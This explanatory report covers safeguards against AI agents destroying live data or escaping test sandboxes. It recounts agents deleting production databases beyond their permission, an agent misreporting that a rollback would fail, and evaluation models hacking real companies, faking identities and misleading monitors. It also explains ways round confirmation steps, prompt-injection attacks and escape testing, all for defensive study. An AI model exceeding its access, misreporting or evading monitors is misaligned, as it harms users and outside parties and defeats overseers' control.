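With delayed deletion, the server hides a deleted record and removes it permanently some days later, so staff can restore it until then. This helps only if somebody notices the mistake in time. If the agent deletes the family's booking on Monday and the firm keeps deleted records for a week, the record still exists on Saturday, but the website may have rented the car to someone else. The firm could hold the car during the delay, or email the customer at once. The agent mustn't have a tool that permanently removes deleted records early, though staff may need one, for example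 when a customer asks the firm to erase personal data.

Deletion protection is a lock on a whole resource, such as a database or a storage volume. Calls to delete the resource fail until somebody removes the lock. The lock doesn't protect the contents, so an agent with a raw connection can still delete every row in a locked database. It is also weak if the agent's credential can remove it, because the agent then needs two calls instead of one. The PocketOS agent deleted a storage volume with a Railway call. A lock would have added a step, but the agent's broad token might have been able to remove the lock too.

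### Confirmation outside the agent's session

Many websites make people type DELETE before they delete something important, which gives a person who is clicking quickly a moment to notice a mistake. A model that has already decided to delete a record can fill in `confirm="DELETE"` in the same call, using the word given in the field's description. A field that asks for the customer's surname is slightly better because the agent has to look at the record first, but the agent still decides whether to delete it.

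Prisma, whose software lets developers manage a database from their application's code, has shipped a confirmation step that an agent can complete without asking anyone. Its command `prisma migrate reset` erases a database and rebuilds the tables. In August 2025, Prisma (2025) announced that version 6.15 could recognise several coding agents, including Claude Code and Cursor, and would ask for explicit confirmation before one of them forced a reset. According to the version 7 documentation, Prisma blocks the command, and the agent is supposed to explain the danger and ask the user. After the user consents, the agent itself sets a variable named `PRISMA_USER_CONSENT_FOR_DANGEROUS_AI_ACTION` and runs the command again. An agent that skips the question can set the same variable. The block probably stops many careless resets, but it relies on the agent to report truthfully that a person agreed.

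Confirmation is stronger when it comes from a person through a channel the agent doesn't control. The Model Context Protocol's *Elicitation* (2026) describes two ways for a server to ask a user for input during a call. In form mode, the answer passes through the client, the software that connects the agent to the server, so a faulty or fully automated client could supply the answer itself. Clients should also pre-fill any default values in the form, so a confirmation form should have no default for the environment.

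In URL mode, the person answers on a separate web page. The specification intends this mode for passwords, payments and other sensitive operations, and the car-hire firm could use it for deletions:

1. The agent calls `apply_deletion`, and the server replies with the address of an approval page.
2. The client shows the person which host the address belongs to and asks whether to open it.
3. The person logs in to the page, reads the plan from the server's own records, and approves or declines it.
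4. The client repeats the call, and the server checks whether it has recorded an approval.

In step 4, the client also sends the answer "accept", but this means only that the person agreed to open the page, so a client that sends it automatically can't approve the deletion. The specification also forbids addresses that log the visitor in, so an agent doesn't get the person's access by reading the address. But an agent that controls a browser where the developer is already logged in could click the button itself. Having the developer approve on their phone avoids this. If the client supports only form mode, the server should refuse the deletion instead of falling back to a form.

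### What a client can infer from tool labels

MCP servers can label their tools, and clients can use the labels to decide when to ask for approval. According to a March blog post from the Model Context Protocol (2026), four labels describe whether a tool only reads, whether its changes may be destructive, whether repeating a call is safe, and whether the tool interacts with outside systems. By default, a client should assume that an unlabelled tool can write, may destroy data, isn't safe to repeat and interacts with outside systems. However, many servers don't label their tools, and clients differ in how strictly they follow the defaults.

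All four labels are hints. The current specification requires clients to treat them as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server, because a server can label a tool read-only and still use it to delete files. If the car-hire firm runs the server itself, its client can reasonably skip the approval prompt for tools marked read-only and show it for tools marked destructive. A read-only label from a stranger's server is not a good reason to skip the prompt.

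None of the labels identifies the environment a tool acts on. A tool that deletes test bookings and one that deletes live bookings have the same correct labels, since both write and destroy data. Labels also apply to the tool and not to each call, so a tool with an `environment` argument has the same labels whether the value is test or live. The Model Context Protocol's maintainers still list labels that change between calls as an open question. A firm that controls both client and server could add its own field, such as `com.example/environment`, in the part of the tool description reserved for custom data, but off-the-shelf clients would ignore it.

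The maintainers advise using labels for prompts and displays, and relying on fixed controls for guarantees. If the system is safe only when a label is true, they want authorization, the connection or the runtime to enforce the property the label describes.

### Experiments on limiting tools

Iyer and Babu tested a filter that recalculates the agent's tool list at every step. A developer first describes what each tool needs, what it produces, how risky it is and which authorization it requires. The filter then searches for the sequence of tools with the lowest score that leads from the current state to the goal:

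score = number of steps + λ × total risk

A low-risk tool adds 0 to the total risk, a medium-risk tool adds 1 and a high-risk tool adds 4. With the risk weight λ set to 2, one high-risk tool counts as much as eight extra steps. The agent can use only the next tools in the chosen sequence, and the filter blocks a risky tool until a trusted step has recorded its authorization. For example, `send_email` is unavailable until the recipient has been confirmed.

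Iyer and Babu used 100 imitation tools and 182 tasks. In 80 of the tasks, a dangerous tool looked useful before the agent was authorized to use it. For each of these, they planted an instruction in an email or file to call such a tool, and they tried three wordings of it. The first agent they tested was a simple program that obeyed every planted instruction if it could.

| Tools offered at each step | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed |
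|---|---|---|
| All 100 | 100% | 100% |
| The ten best keyword matches | 100% | 100% |
| Every tool that could run at that point | 75% | 100% |
| Next tools on the shortest path, ignoring risk | 25% | 100% |
| Full filter, λ = 0.5 | 0% | 89% |
| Full filter, λ = 2 | 0% | 100% |

With λ = 0.5, the filter chose short paths through dangerous tools and then withheld those tools, so 11% of all tasks failed. With λ = 2, it chose the longer authorized path. When each of seven commercial and open models replaced the simple program, attacks succeeded 25% of the time if the filter ignored risk and never with the full filter. The full filter used about 17% more tokens (the units of text that models process).

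The 0% follows almost directly from the design, because the agent can't call a tool that the harness won't run. It is more informative that the filter didn't reduce the number of completed tasks at λ = 2, but Iyer and Babu wrote the tasks and tool descriptions themselves and haven't tried an independent benchmark. When planted text could forge an authorization, the attack success rate returned to 25%. The benchmark also counts reading a file as approval to delete it. A similar rule at the car-hire firm would unlock deletion once the agent had looked up any booking, even the wrong one. The filter doesn't check arguments either, so an agent with permission to delete could still delete the wrong record.

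*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that does check arguments. A program between the agent and its tools compares every call with a list of rules and blocks any call that no rule allows. The car-hire firm's rule might allow `delete_booking` only if `environment` is `staging` and `id` is the one in the task. A language model writes the rules from the user's request and proposes changes as the agent learns more. A solver, a program that settles logical questions exactly, determines whether each change would permit anything new. Changes that only remove permissions take effect immediately, and the others need approval. On AgentDojo, a public benchmark of planted instructions, 6% of the changes needed approval.

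According to Shi and colleagues, 39.9% of the attacks in AgentDojo succeeded without Progent and 1.0% with it. On a second benchmark, ASB, the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%, and the agents remained as useful on both. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) argues that such guarantees depend on the rules being correct and complete, and that people make mistakes when writing them by hand. It adds that planted text might lead the system to loosen its own rules. The approval step guards against this, unless the firm sets Progent to approve every change automatically.

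Both projects measured attacks, but the car-hire firm worries more about honest mistakes. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) is closer to its problem. There, tools carried out any well-formed call, even one that broke the business's rules, such as a cancellation the policy didn't permit. With a low-cost agent, 78% of the observed failures left the data in a wrong state without any error message. The researchers added four checks that read the database before a change and blocked the change if it broke a known rule. Task success rose from 29.6% to 42.0% with gpt-4o-mini, and a second set of runs showed nearly the same gain. A stronger model would probably make fewer such mistakes, so the checks might help less.

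These results deserve some caution as a group. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 71 works on tracing and controlling agents and found that those without peer review were concentrated in areas such as runtime enforcement.

### Prisma's removal of its reset command

In July 2026, Prisma went beyond its confirmation step and described a version with no reset command. The company's own post promotes the product and contains no test results. Madden (2026), in *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database*, writes that older versions suggested a reset whenever the database got into a state they couldn't handle, and that people and agents followed the suggestion. Error messages also named the option that would override a warning, such as `--force`, so an agent trying to get past the error could see what to try next.

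Blocking Prisma's `reset` command would not have prevented one reported deletion of a live database's tables. AI Incident Database's *Prisma* lists a developer's report from 28 July 2026 about a Claude Opus 5 agent that was repairing the structure of a personal project's database. The agent ran `prisma migrate diff`, whose name suggests a harmless comparison, and gave the live database's address as the "shadow database", a scratch copy that Prisma wipes while it plans a change. Prisma dropped all 22 tables. According to Madden, Prisma 8 plans changes by comparing two versions of the database's description without connecting to any database, so it has no scratch copy to wipe.

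Other destructive changes are still possible in Prisma 8. The command `db update` stops before a change that would destroy data and lists what it would remove. An agent can add `-y` to accept the listed changes. This is narrower than the old override, which accepted any loss, but Madden describes a flag rather than a token from an earlier plan, so an agent that adds `-y` on its first attempt may accept a list that nobody has read. To empty the database this way, the agent would first have to empty the description file. Madden says reviewers could plainly see that edit, but this helps only if somebody reviews the file before the command runs.

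Prisma 8 also records in each database which version of the description it matches, and a migration (a planned change to the structure) runs only on the version it was written for. Madden says this catches a wrong connection string. As described, the check wouldn't catch one if staging and live were at the same version, which is common just before a new change, because the record identifies the database's structure and not its environment.

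Madden acknowledges that no tool can stop an agent with the database's credentials from opening its own connection. Prisma plans a service that would run migrations remotely, so the agent would hold a token for the service instead of the database's password.

### Narrow tools alongside a shell

Narrow tools can make an agent less useful. Somebody has to write and maintain each function, and the car-hire firm's developers can't foresee every job. An agent with a shell could correct a misspelled street name in 200 test records in a minute, but one with only `find_booking` and `delete_test_booking` couldn't do it at all. Experiments show that checks that block known mistakes can raise task success, and Iyer and Babu's filter didn't prevent any task at its better setting. But every task in their benchmark had a suitable tool, so the results don't show what happens when one is missing.

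Coding agents need a shell to run tests and build programs. *Building an Internal Coding Agent at Zup* (2026) describes the shell as the agent's most useful and most dangerous tool. The developers found that they had to design safety rules for all the tools together, because securing each tool separately left gaps. A carefully designed deletion function adds little protection if the agent can reach the same database through the shell.

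An agent won't necessarily choose a narrow tool when a more powerful one is available. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026) gave eleven models a choice between more and less powerful tools. Six of them picked an unnecessarily powerful tool more than 30% of the time, and one small model, Qwen3-8B, did so 64.9% of the time. The models did this more often after a tool had failed, so a rejected call to `delete_test_booking` could make the agent more likely to try the shell.

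The firm can keep both tools if they don't share access. The shell runs in an isolated runtime with no database credentials and no network path to either database. The deletion function runs on a separate server, which holds the staging credential and checks every identifier. The agent can then edit code and run tests freely, but it can change bookings only through the function. The function's code must stay outside the folder the agent may edit, or the agent could rewrite the check. To fix the misspelled street name, the agent could write a script and test it inside the runtime on a copy of the staging data. A developer could then run the script on staging.

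## When hosting platforms let test work reach live data

The car-hire firm in these examples runs its own booking API, so it can issue a staging key or leave out a deletion tool. Many small firms instead rent their databases and servers from a hosting platform. The platform decides what kinds of key exist and what a deletion call does, the customer decides which keys to create and where to keep them, and the agent's maker decides which commands can run without approval. When an agent doing test work deletes live data, each of the three can point to something another could have done to prevent it.

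### Replit's shared database

Replit lets people build software by describing it to an agent, and also hosts the finished application and its database. Jason Lemkin, who founded the software business community SaaStr, tested it in July 2025. Fortune (2025), citing his social media posts about the test, reported that the agent changed the live system without permission and wiped data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies.

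Lemkin had declared a "code and action freeze" to prevent any change to the live system, but the freeze was only an instruction, and the agent's commands still went through. The agent later acknowledged that it had acted without authorisation, but it also wrongly told Lemkin that a rollback, which returns a database to an earlier state, would not work. Such an error can make a recoverable loss permanent, for example if the user believes it and starts rebuilding the database by hand. After a deletion, it's safer to check the platform's own restore page than to ask the agent.

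Replit then introduced automatic separation of development and production databases, along with a planning-only mode in which users can discuss changes without the agent making any. Separate databases alone would have prevented the deletion if the agent's credential had opened only the development one, because the same commands would have emptied a table of test data instead. Automatic separation also protects users who have never heard of a staging environment, and a service that writes code for its customers probably has many of them.

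The planning-only mode would have helped only while it was switched on, and only if Replit's software withheld the tools from the model instead of asking it not to use them. Lemkin would probably have used the mode, since he wanted a freeze. But he would have had to switch it off to continue building, and with a single database, the agent could then have deleted the same records.

Lemkin's posts are the main evidence for what happened, though Replit's decision to separate the databases suggests that they were not separate before. Responsibility is also fairly clear, because Replit ran the platform and made the agent, so it controlled almost everything that could have kept test and live data apart.

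### One call at PocketOS

PocketOS, which supplies car-rental software, kept its live database with the hosting company Railway on a volume, a virtual disk for a service's files. An agent deleted that volume on 24 April 2026.

The fullest account comes from the founder of PocketOS, Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, which he posted the next day. The agent was Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, running Claude Opus 4.6. It was doing a routine task in staging when it met a credential mismatch, and it decided to fix this by deleting a Railway volume. It looked for a token and found one in a file unrelated to the task. PocketOS had created that token to add and remove custom domains, the web addresses at which people reach its services. The agent put the token in a request to Railway's API with this instruction:

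```
mutation { volumeDelete(volumeId: "3d2c42fb-...") }
```

The instruction contains an operation and an identifier but no environment. Railway's server accepted the token and deleted the live volume without requiring confirmation. According to Crane, the deletion took nine seconds and also removed the volume's backups, so the most recent copy he could restore was three months old.

On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect cars from rental businesses that had no record of who they were. Crane spent the day helping his customers rebuild bookings from Stripe payments, calendars and confirmation emails. Stripe kept billing some newer customers who no longer had an account in the restored database.

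Accounts differ on how the agent got its access. Jacobs wrote in *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)* that PocketOS had allowed the agent to operate with production-level access. Crane says that the agent went looking for the token and that he didn't know the token gave that much access. Railway's own account, by Abdelwahab in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, supports Crane on the search, describing a long-lived token that the agent found on the user's machine.

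### What happened to the data

Crane wrote his post before he knew whether Railway could recover any of the data, and some early records treat the loss as final. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an AI-generated entry in an AI incident monitor, lists "significant data loss" among the effects.

The data was restored that weekend, so the lasting harm to PocketOS and its customers was the weekend's disruption. Crane announced the recovery on Sunday, Leib (2026) reports in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* for ABC News. Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, told ABC that his team had restored the backups 30 minutes after connecting with Crane. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) describes the data as restored "apparently in full", and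 Abdelwahab writes that the customer has all of it. The recovery is probably real, since Crane and Railway agree on it after being in open dispute a day earlier, but no outsider seems to have checked that it is complete.

The 30 minutes are hard to reconcile with the 30 hours in Crane's first post. In that post, Crane says he alerted Cooper on X within ten minutes of the deletion and that Cooper replied. He later said that Cooper stepped in fast "the moment he found out". Neither man explains why more than a day passed before Cooper stepped in.

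Crane and Railway also describe the backups differently. According to Railway's documentation, which Crane quotes, wiping a volume deletes all its backups. He concludes that they were only snapshots stored in the same place as the original. Abdelwahab says that Railway also keeps "disaster backups" at another site for every customer, even those who haven't set up backups. The API call had deleted the records of the customer's own backups along with the volume, which made them look unavailable in the dashboard. So copies existed, but Crane could not see or restore them, and a firm can't plan its recovery around such backups.

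### The agent's "confession"

Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the volume, and the agent replied that it had guessed instead of checking and had violated every principle it was given. Crane presents this reply as the agent's on-the-record statement. Like the coding assistant's confession in NordLayer's story, the reply is weak evidence of what led to the deletion, because by then the conversation included the rules, the deletion and a question that presumed a fault. Several programmers on the discussion site Hacker News made this objection, and others replied that people also invent reasons for what they did. Any reasoning the agent wrote before the deletion would be better evidence, though still imperfect, but Crane's post doesn't include any.

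Parts of the text can still be checked against other sources. The agent quoted a rule against running "destructive/irreversible git commands" without a request from the user. Crane says this matches Cursor's published instructions and his own project rules. Git records versions of code, and deleting a volume through a web API isn't a git command, so the agent hadn't broken the wording of the rule, which apparently wasn't written with volumes in mind.

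The agent also wrote that it hadn't checked whether staging and production shared the volume's identifier. A shared identifier is plausible, because Railway's *Manage Volumes with the Public API* distinguishes a volume from a volume instance, which is the volume in one specific environment, and the agent's call specifies a volume. One commenter on Hacker News took it as settled that PocketOS had a single volume for both environments. Neither Crane nor Abdelwahab confirms this, and Abdelwahab calls it a production volume.

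### What would have stopped it

The table sorts the possible changes by their effect on this one deletion.

| Change | Who could have made it | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the domain token where the agent can't read it | PocketOS | Stops the deletion, unless another live token is within reach |
| Offer a token that can only change domains, for PocketOS to use | Railway | Stops the deletion, even if the agent finds the token |
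| Use a token limited to the live environment | PocketOS | Probably doesn't stop it, because the volume is in that environment |
| Use a token limited to staging | PocketOS | Stops it if the volume was only in the live environment, but can't manage live domains |
| Ask a person before running network commands | Cursor or PocketOS | Makes it less likely, if the person reads the command |
| Require the caller to confirm with a typed word | Railway | Makes it slightly less likely |
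| Write a broader rule against deletion | Cursor or PocketOS | Makes it less likely |
| Delay deletions through the API | Railway | Doesn't stop it, but allows an undo |
| Copy the database to another provider every day | PocketOS | Doesn't stop it, but limits the loss to a day |

Crane's only reliable option would have been to keep the token off the machine where the agent worked. Railway's staging and live environments share an API address, so a firewall blocking that address would have stopped the deletion but also any legitimate staging work that needed the API.

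The rows about limited tokens bear on Railway's claim that "the right scope existed". Railway's project tokens can be limited to one environment, so Crane was wrong to say that nobody could scope a token by environment. But PocketOS needed the token for custom domains, which usually belong to a live service. If these did, the token needed access to the same environment that held the database. Railway's *Public API* lists account, workspace and project tokens that a customer can create in the dashboard, and none of them is limited by operation, so Crane's complaint holds on that point, which probably mattered most.

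Even a token limited to managing domains could have done harm. As one critic on Hacker News pointed out, an agent that can remove a live service's web address can take the service offline. Removing an address is much easier to reverse than deleting a database.

### What Railway knew and what it changed

In August 2025, Railway announced that deleted volumes would stay recoverable for 48 hours, partly because some customers had "selected the wrong environment" (Railway, 2025). This covered deletions in the dashboard, but the API still deleted volumes immediately, and its documentation warned that the deletion was permanent. By February 2026, an engineering post by Abdelwahab had described a delayed deletion process for volumes, so the remaining step was to connect the API to it.

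A Railway customer lost live data through the same gap on 13 April, 11 days before the PocketOS deletion. *Postgress volume lost* (antjanlaban, 2026), a request on Railway's support forum, describes a database that wouldn't start because two volumes had the same location. The customer used `volumeDelete` to remove one of them, but picked the one with the production data. A Railway employee answered that the API bypassed the 48-hour safeguard and that the deletion was permanent.

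This earlier case weakens part of Railway's explanation. Abdelwahab argues that a person knows the difference between production and staging even when the API treats them alike, while an agent often doesn't. But antjanlaban describes personally choosing the wrong volume and doesn't mention an agent. The employee's reply doesn't mention disaster backups. Perhaps the support team didn't know it could use them for a customer's mistake, or it took the matter up elsewhere, since the reply refers to a duplicate thread.

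Railway changed the API within days of the PocketOS deletion. Railway's *Undoable volume deletes, standard SSH, auto-deploy toggle* (1 May 2026) confirms that deletions through the API now also wait 48 hours. Railway delays the deletion of backups too. In *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?*, a staff member told sungkhum that the API call now has the same grace period as the dashboard.

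An agent with the same token can still delete the volume. Abdelwahab says the problem can't happen again, but that is true only of an immediate and permanent loss. Somebody now has 48 hours to notice the deletion and reverse it, so if it happens at 5 pm on a Friday, they have until 5 pm on Sunday. Railway emails a restoration link when it queues a deletion, but a team that doesn't check that inbox over the weekend could miss it.

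The delay could confuse an agent. In August 2026, meirelon reported in *Detached volumes can't be deleted* that deletions had no effect even though the API returned success. The volume still appeared in the list during the 48-hour delay, so the customer kept repeating the command. An agent might do the same, or look for a more forceful command. A status such as "queued for deletion" in the list would make this less likely.

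Railway's other measures deal with the deletion less directly:

- It promised to make the reach of each token clearer when a customer creates one. The broad account token is still available, with a warning not to share it.
- It recommends its remote MCP server, which issues short-lived tokens and leaves none on the user's disk. The user chooses which workspaces and projects the agent can reach. If staging and production are in the same project, that choice doesn't separate them.
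- Its new Guardrails feature lets administrators disable certain actions for other staff. When Abdelwahab wrote, it covered two ways of exposing a service to the internet and no deletions.

Abdelwahab claims an agent can't "go rogue" through the MCP server, because the tools there are predefined. But the PocketOS agent called the API directly, and it could do so again if an old token were still on the machine.

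### Who could have known, and who could have acted

Crane blames Railway more than Cursor because, he says, Railway's faults were in its design and affected every customer. A single authenticated request could destroy live data, and in his view every token was effectively a master key. Railway was also promoting its MCP server to users of coding agents the day before the deletion. He wants confirmations that an agent can't complete by itself, tokens with narrower permissions, backups stored apart from the original data, and published recovery times.

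Railway replies that its API worked as designed. Automated deployment scripts have long relied on the API to run requests with a valid token immediately, and the agent's request looked the same as theirs. The company does concede that the easiest way to create a token gave the token more access than the work required.

On Hacker News, many commenters put most of the blame on Crane, arguing that he had left a production credential where an agent could read it and had trusted a single provider with every recent backup. Some dismissed his demand for a confirmation step, because an agent attempting a deletion would answer yes, and blamed the token's permissions instead. Others defended him in part. One called storing the token bad hygiene but an understandable mistake, and another blamed Railway for issuing an all-powerful key without a clear warning. Replying as jeremyccrane in *An AI agent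 deleted our production database. The agent's confession is below*, Crane said that PocketOS had followed Cursor's rules and believed it had protected all its keys.

Railway knew what the token could do because it had designed the token types and issued this one. PocketOS could have found out with a harmless query for the account holder's name and email, which, according to Railway's current documentation, works only with an account token, the broadest type. But a customer who created a token to manage domains has little reason to run that test unless something suggests that the token does more. Cursor was even less able to know, since it had played no part in creating the token, which the agent found in a file.

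Only Railway could offer a domain-only token or delay deletions for every customer, but PocketOS could have chosen a narrower token, revoked it when the domain work was finished, or stored it elsewhere. The critics are therefore right to hold PocketOS responsible for where the token was stored and for the backups, which it could have copied to another provider without knowing anything about tokens. They are less convincing when they treat the token's permissions as the customer's decision, because Railway could have narrowed them for all its customers at once, including those who never read the documentation.

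Cursor could not have narrowed the token's permissions, but it could have controlled whether its agent ran the command. Cursor and Railway are separate companies, although ABC's report calls Cursor Railway's product, so Railway had no say in what Cursor's agent ran without approval. Crane quotes documentation in which Cursor promises guardrails that can stop commands from altering or destroying production environments. He also reports that in December 2025 a member of Cursor's team acknowledged a critical bug in how its Plan Mode enforced limits. Cursor markets that mode as read-only until the user approves a plan.

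A commenter on Hacker News quoted a later post by Crane saying that the agent was in Plan Mode when it deleted the volume. Crane's original account doesn't mention this, and another commenter thought it couldn't be true. If it is true, Cursor bears much more of the responsibility, because Plan Mode should have stopped the request whatever the token allowed. It would also suggest that Replit's planning-only mode could fail, since that mode also depends on software to enforce it. The session's settings and logs could resolve the question, but Crane hasn't published them, and Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic when it reported the recovery.

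## When evaluations reached live systems

At PocketOS, the agent had both a powerful key and an open network path within reach. Cybersecurity evaluations should prevent that kind of access. To test how well a model can hack, a company puts it in an isolated runtime with imitation targets and no internet connection, so that it can't damage real systems. In 2026, models broke into real organisations from several environments that were meant to be isolated, because the environments had internet access and the companies behind the tests believed they didn't.

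### Anthropic's four incidents

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), Anthropic began reviewing its own tests on 23 July, stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations the same day, and had identified three incidents by the next day. On 27 July it contacted the three affected organisations, and the two it reached hadn't noticed anything. In September, Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident, which had happened in January.

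All four incidents took place in capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a machine on a fictional network and retrieve a piece of secret text, the flag. SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models’ ‘biased reasoning’* reports that Irregular, a company that runs security tests for AI developers, built all four exercises. The models had their usual safety training but ran without the filters on Anthropic's public products, because the tests measure what a model can do without those filters. Each prompt said that there was no internet access.

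| Model | Runs | What led it outside | What it did there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early version of Opus 4.6 | 1 | It disabled its own target by accident and then found a third party's machine | Gained administrator access, changed settings and viewed one person's details |
| Opus 4.7 | 4 | It had trouble reaching its target and found a real company with the same name | Took credentials, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records |
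| Mythos 5 | 1 | It planned to reach its target by publishing a harmful package in a public software registry | Fifteen outside systems ran the package, and the model got into a security company's live database |
| Internal research model | 1 | It couldn't reach its target and looked for alternatives online | Broke into one company's application, then stopped |

In three of the four incidents, the agent went outside the test environment after it lost its intended target or failed to reach it. The car-hire agent might do the same if the staging environment were down.

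In the Opus 4.6 run, the model disabled its target and then tried eight times to end the task. It couldn't, so it carried on and found somebody else's machine. Anthropic mentions these attempts to stop and says it is less concerned about this incident than about the others. A tool that ends the run and records a reason is easy to add to any harness, and it might have prevented the break-in here.

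Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose web address happened to match the name Irregular had chosen for a fictional firm. A reserved domain ending such as `.test` would have prevented this. On a closed network, the name couldn't have led to a real site, which may be why nobody checked it.

OpenAI had a very similar case. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* reports that Irregular found OpenAI's models mistakenly had internet access in one of its tests and broke into a real website with the same name as the fictional company. The two competing developers used the same supplier, so the same kind of mistake affected both.

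### How the connection came to be open

Anthropic blames a "misunderstanding" between the two companies and a "misconfiguration" of the machines that it says neither company knew about. An unnamed source gave Axios a somewhat different account, in which the environments had internet access so that evaluators could see what the models could realistically do, but the companies hadn't fully agreed on procedures and safeguards. If so, somebody turned the connection on deliberately, and the mistake was saying in the prompt that there wasn't one.

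Anthropic's account is first-hand, but it comes from one of the two companies at fault. The source's account is anonymous and may apply mainly to OpenAI's case. The same weakness appears in both accounts. Anthropic wrote the sentence about the network, Irregular's environment determined whether it was true, and apparently nobody checked the sentence against the environment before the runs started. A car-hire firm has the same gap if its developer writes the prompt and a contractor sets up the staging environment.

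Some open connections were also harder to find than others. The container in the Opus 4.7 incident had direct internet access. Mythos 5 reached the internet with credentials it found inside the exercise, according to Anthropic's September assessment. A test request from the agent's own container would have revealed the direct access but could easily have missed the route through the credentials.

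The January incident went unnoticed until August. Anthropic monitored some high-risk evaluations in real time, but it generally ran automated reviews afterwards on only a sample of transcripts. In 2026 the company temporarily moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, but it admits that this effort overlooked evaluations, especially those run with outside partners.

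In July, Anthropic judged the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models. In September, it retracted part of that judgment because it had relied on the models' stated beliefs. The correction makes the models look worse, but it doesn't change the explanation of how they got online.

### Why the first review missed a case

The first review covered 141,006 runs in which Anthropic thought Claude could have had internet access. The company had too many runs to read and wanted to disclose any incidents quickly, so it relied on what it calls an agentic search, in which an AI agent looks through the material. The search missed a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access. Anthropic found them in August, when it was assembling transcripts for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. They included the transcript of the January incident.

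Leaks from a closed environment are generally hard to look for. Listing the runs that could have reached the internet means relying on what people believed about which environments were open, and those beliefs had just turned out to be wrong.

The second search relied much less on such a list. It covered about 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from evaluations unrelated to hacking. The first stage looked for direct signs of a connection, such as public IP addresses and web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or about 2%. Claude then reviewed those and found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity.

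Having Claude review Claude's transcripts is a weakness, since the Mythos 5 transcript had misled some of Anthropic's other monitors. But the second search did identify that incident, so the transcript did not mislead it in the same way.

A simpler check for a firm with one agent is to read its firewall log. If all traffic leaves through the firewall, the log lists every outside host that the agent's machine contacted, regardless of the configuration or the agent's reasoning. Anthropic acknowledges that both it and Irregular could have reviewed network logs more thoroughly.

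METR (2026) also did an initial scan of its own evaluations and said on 31 August that it had no evidence of agents hacking third parties in them. It promised a more detailed update. The result is encouraging but not conclusive, given what Anthropic's first search missed.

### Tests with the internet on deliberately

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, deliberately gave models live internet access in its cybersecurity tests of July 2026. The models ran with their cyber safety classifiers off, and nobody had told them to avoid the internet.

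KRDO reports that agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations in 10 of the institute's 122 runs. Axios counts 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents created fake identities on GitHub, sent deceptive emails and tried to get malicious code into an open-source project. The researchers trace the actions to a few connected behaviours, so the 19 are not separate cases. They found no evidence of real-world harm and worked with GitHub to remove what the agents had left behind and notify the users involved.

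The institute's ten runs in 122 come to about 8%, and Anthropic's six in 141,006 to about 0.004%. The two rates measure different things, because Anthropic's total counts every run that might have had an internet connection, and most of them probably didn't. The institute's figure is a better guide to what happens when an agent told to hack has internet access, but it is imprecise. If the runs were independent, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 5% to 14%. An agent that only has to tidy up bookings should do such things far less often.

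Deliberate access has the advantage that testers know they have to watch the agent. The institute doesn't seem to have been well prepared to do so. It started adding network controls and live monitoring only after these runs, and these should block an agent before it reaches an outside system.

### Checking that an environment is sealed

Anthropic's advice on wording prompts, published on 31 August, is part of a longer list of practices for its outside testers, which the company also follows internally. The table shows how the main practices relate to the four incidents.

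| Measure | Effect on the four incidents | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|
| Allow no internet access by default, except to the model's own API | Would have prevented all four | A flaw in the isolation |
| Keep API keys outside the environment | Little, because these agents didn't need the keys | Other credentials inside the exercise |
| Check the isolation before every evaluation | Would have found the open connection, if the check covered every machine the agent could reach | Changes during the run |
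| Confirm that the task has a solution | Might have removed the reason to look elsewhere | An agent can break its own target, as Opus 4.6 did |
| Run a live monitor that knows the scope and can end the run | Could have stopped each run early | Actions that the monitor misjudges |

The check before each evaluation is the cheapest of these and would probably have made the most difference. An open connection is usually there in every run, so a single harmless request can reveal it, as long as the request comes from the right place. The car-hire firm could extend its test of the egress rule like this:

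1. Set up a small outside server that only records who contacts it.
2. Try to reach that server from every machine that the agent can log in to, using every credential it could find there. Try both the server's name and its numeric address.
3. Send the same request from an ordinary office computer. If this fails too, the server is down and the first result means nothing.
4. Leave the server running during the agent's work and repeat the requests at intervals, in case somebody changes the configuration.

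A list of settings can't replace these requests, because it may not describe the machines correctly. If a request gets through, the firm should cancel the run rather than add a warning to the prompt and carry on, because a warning tells the agent about the boundary without enforcing it.

Such a check can miss software flaws, which can break a seal just as misconfiguration can. A harmless request doesn't reveal a flaw that only an agent trying hard to get out will find. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents got past an enforced boundary through a previously unknown software flaw and reached live systems at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

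Anthropic asks its partners to conduct supervised escape attempts to find such flaws. The model first analyses the configuration, then tries to escape. Internet access stays off, and ideally a second isolated runtime surrounds the first. Anthropic recommends testing at length because an evaluation can involve hundreds or thousands of runs.

If an agent finds a way out of its test environment in 0.1% of runs, independently each time, 100 trial runs will miss the weakness about 90% of the time. An evaluation of 1,000 runs would then have about a 63% chance of at least one escape. To have a 95% chance of finding the weakness first, testers would need about 3,000 trial runs, three times as many as the evaluation itself. Few firms will do this, so an environment that passes a short escape test could still have a flaw that shows up later.

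Anthropic's experience suggests that misconfiguration is a more common problem than models breaking out of isolation. When it ran automated monitors over recent internal evaluations of unreleased models, it found no case of a model breaking out of its isolation tooling to reach outside resources it wasn't meant to have. It did find various misconfigurations that models had used, though none led to an outside system being compromised. It has since moved its high-risk internal tests to stronger isolation and has models attack that isolation to find weaknesses.

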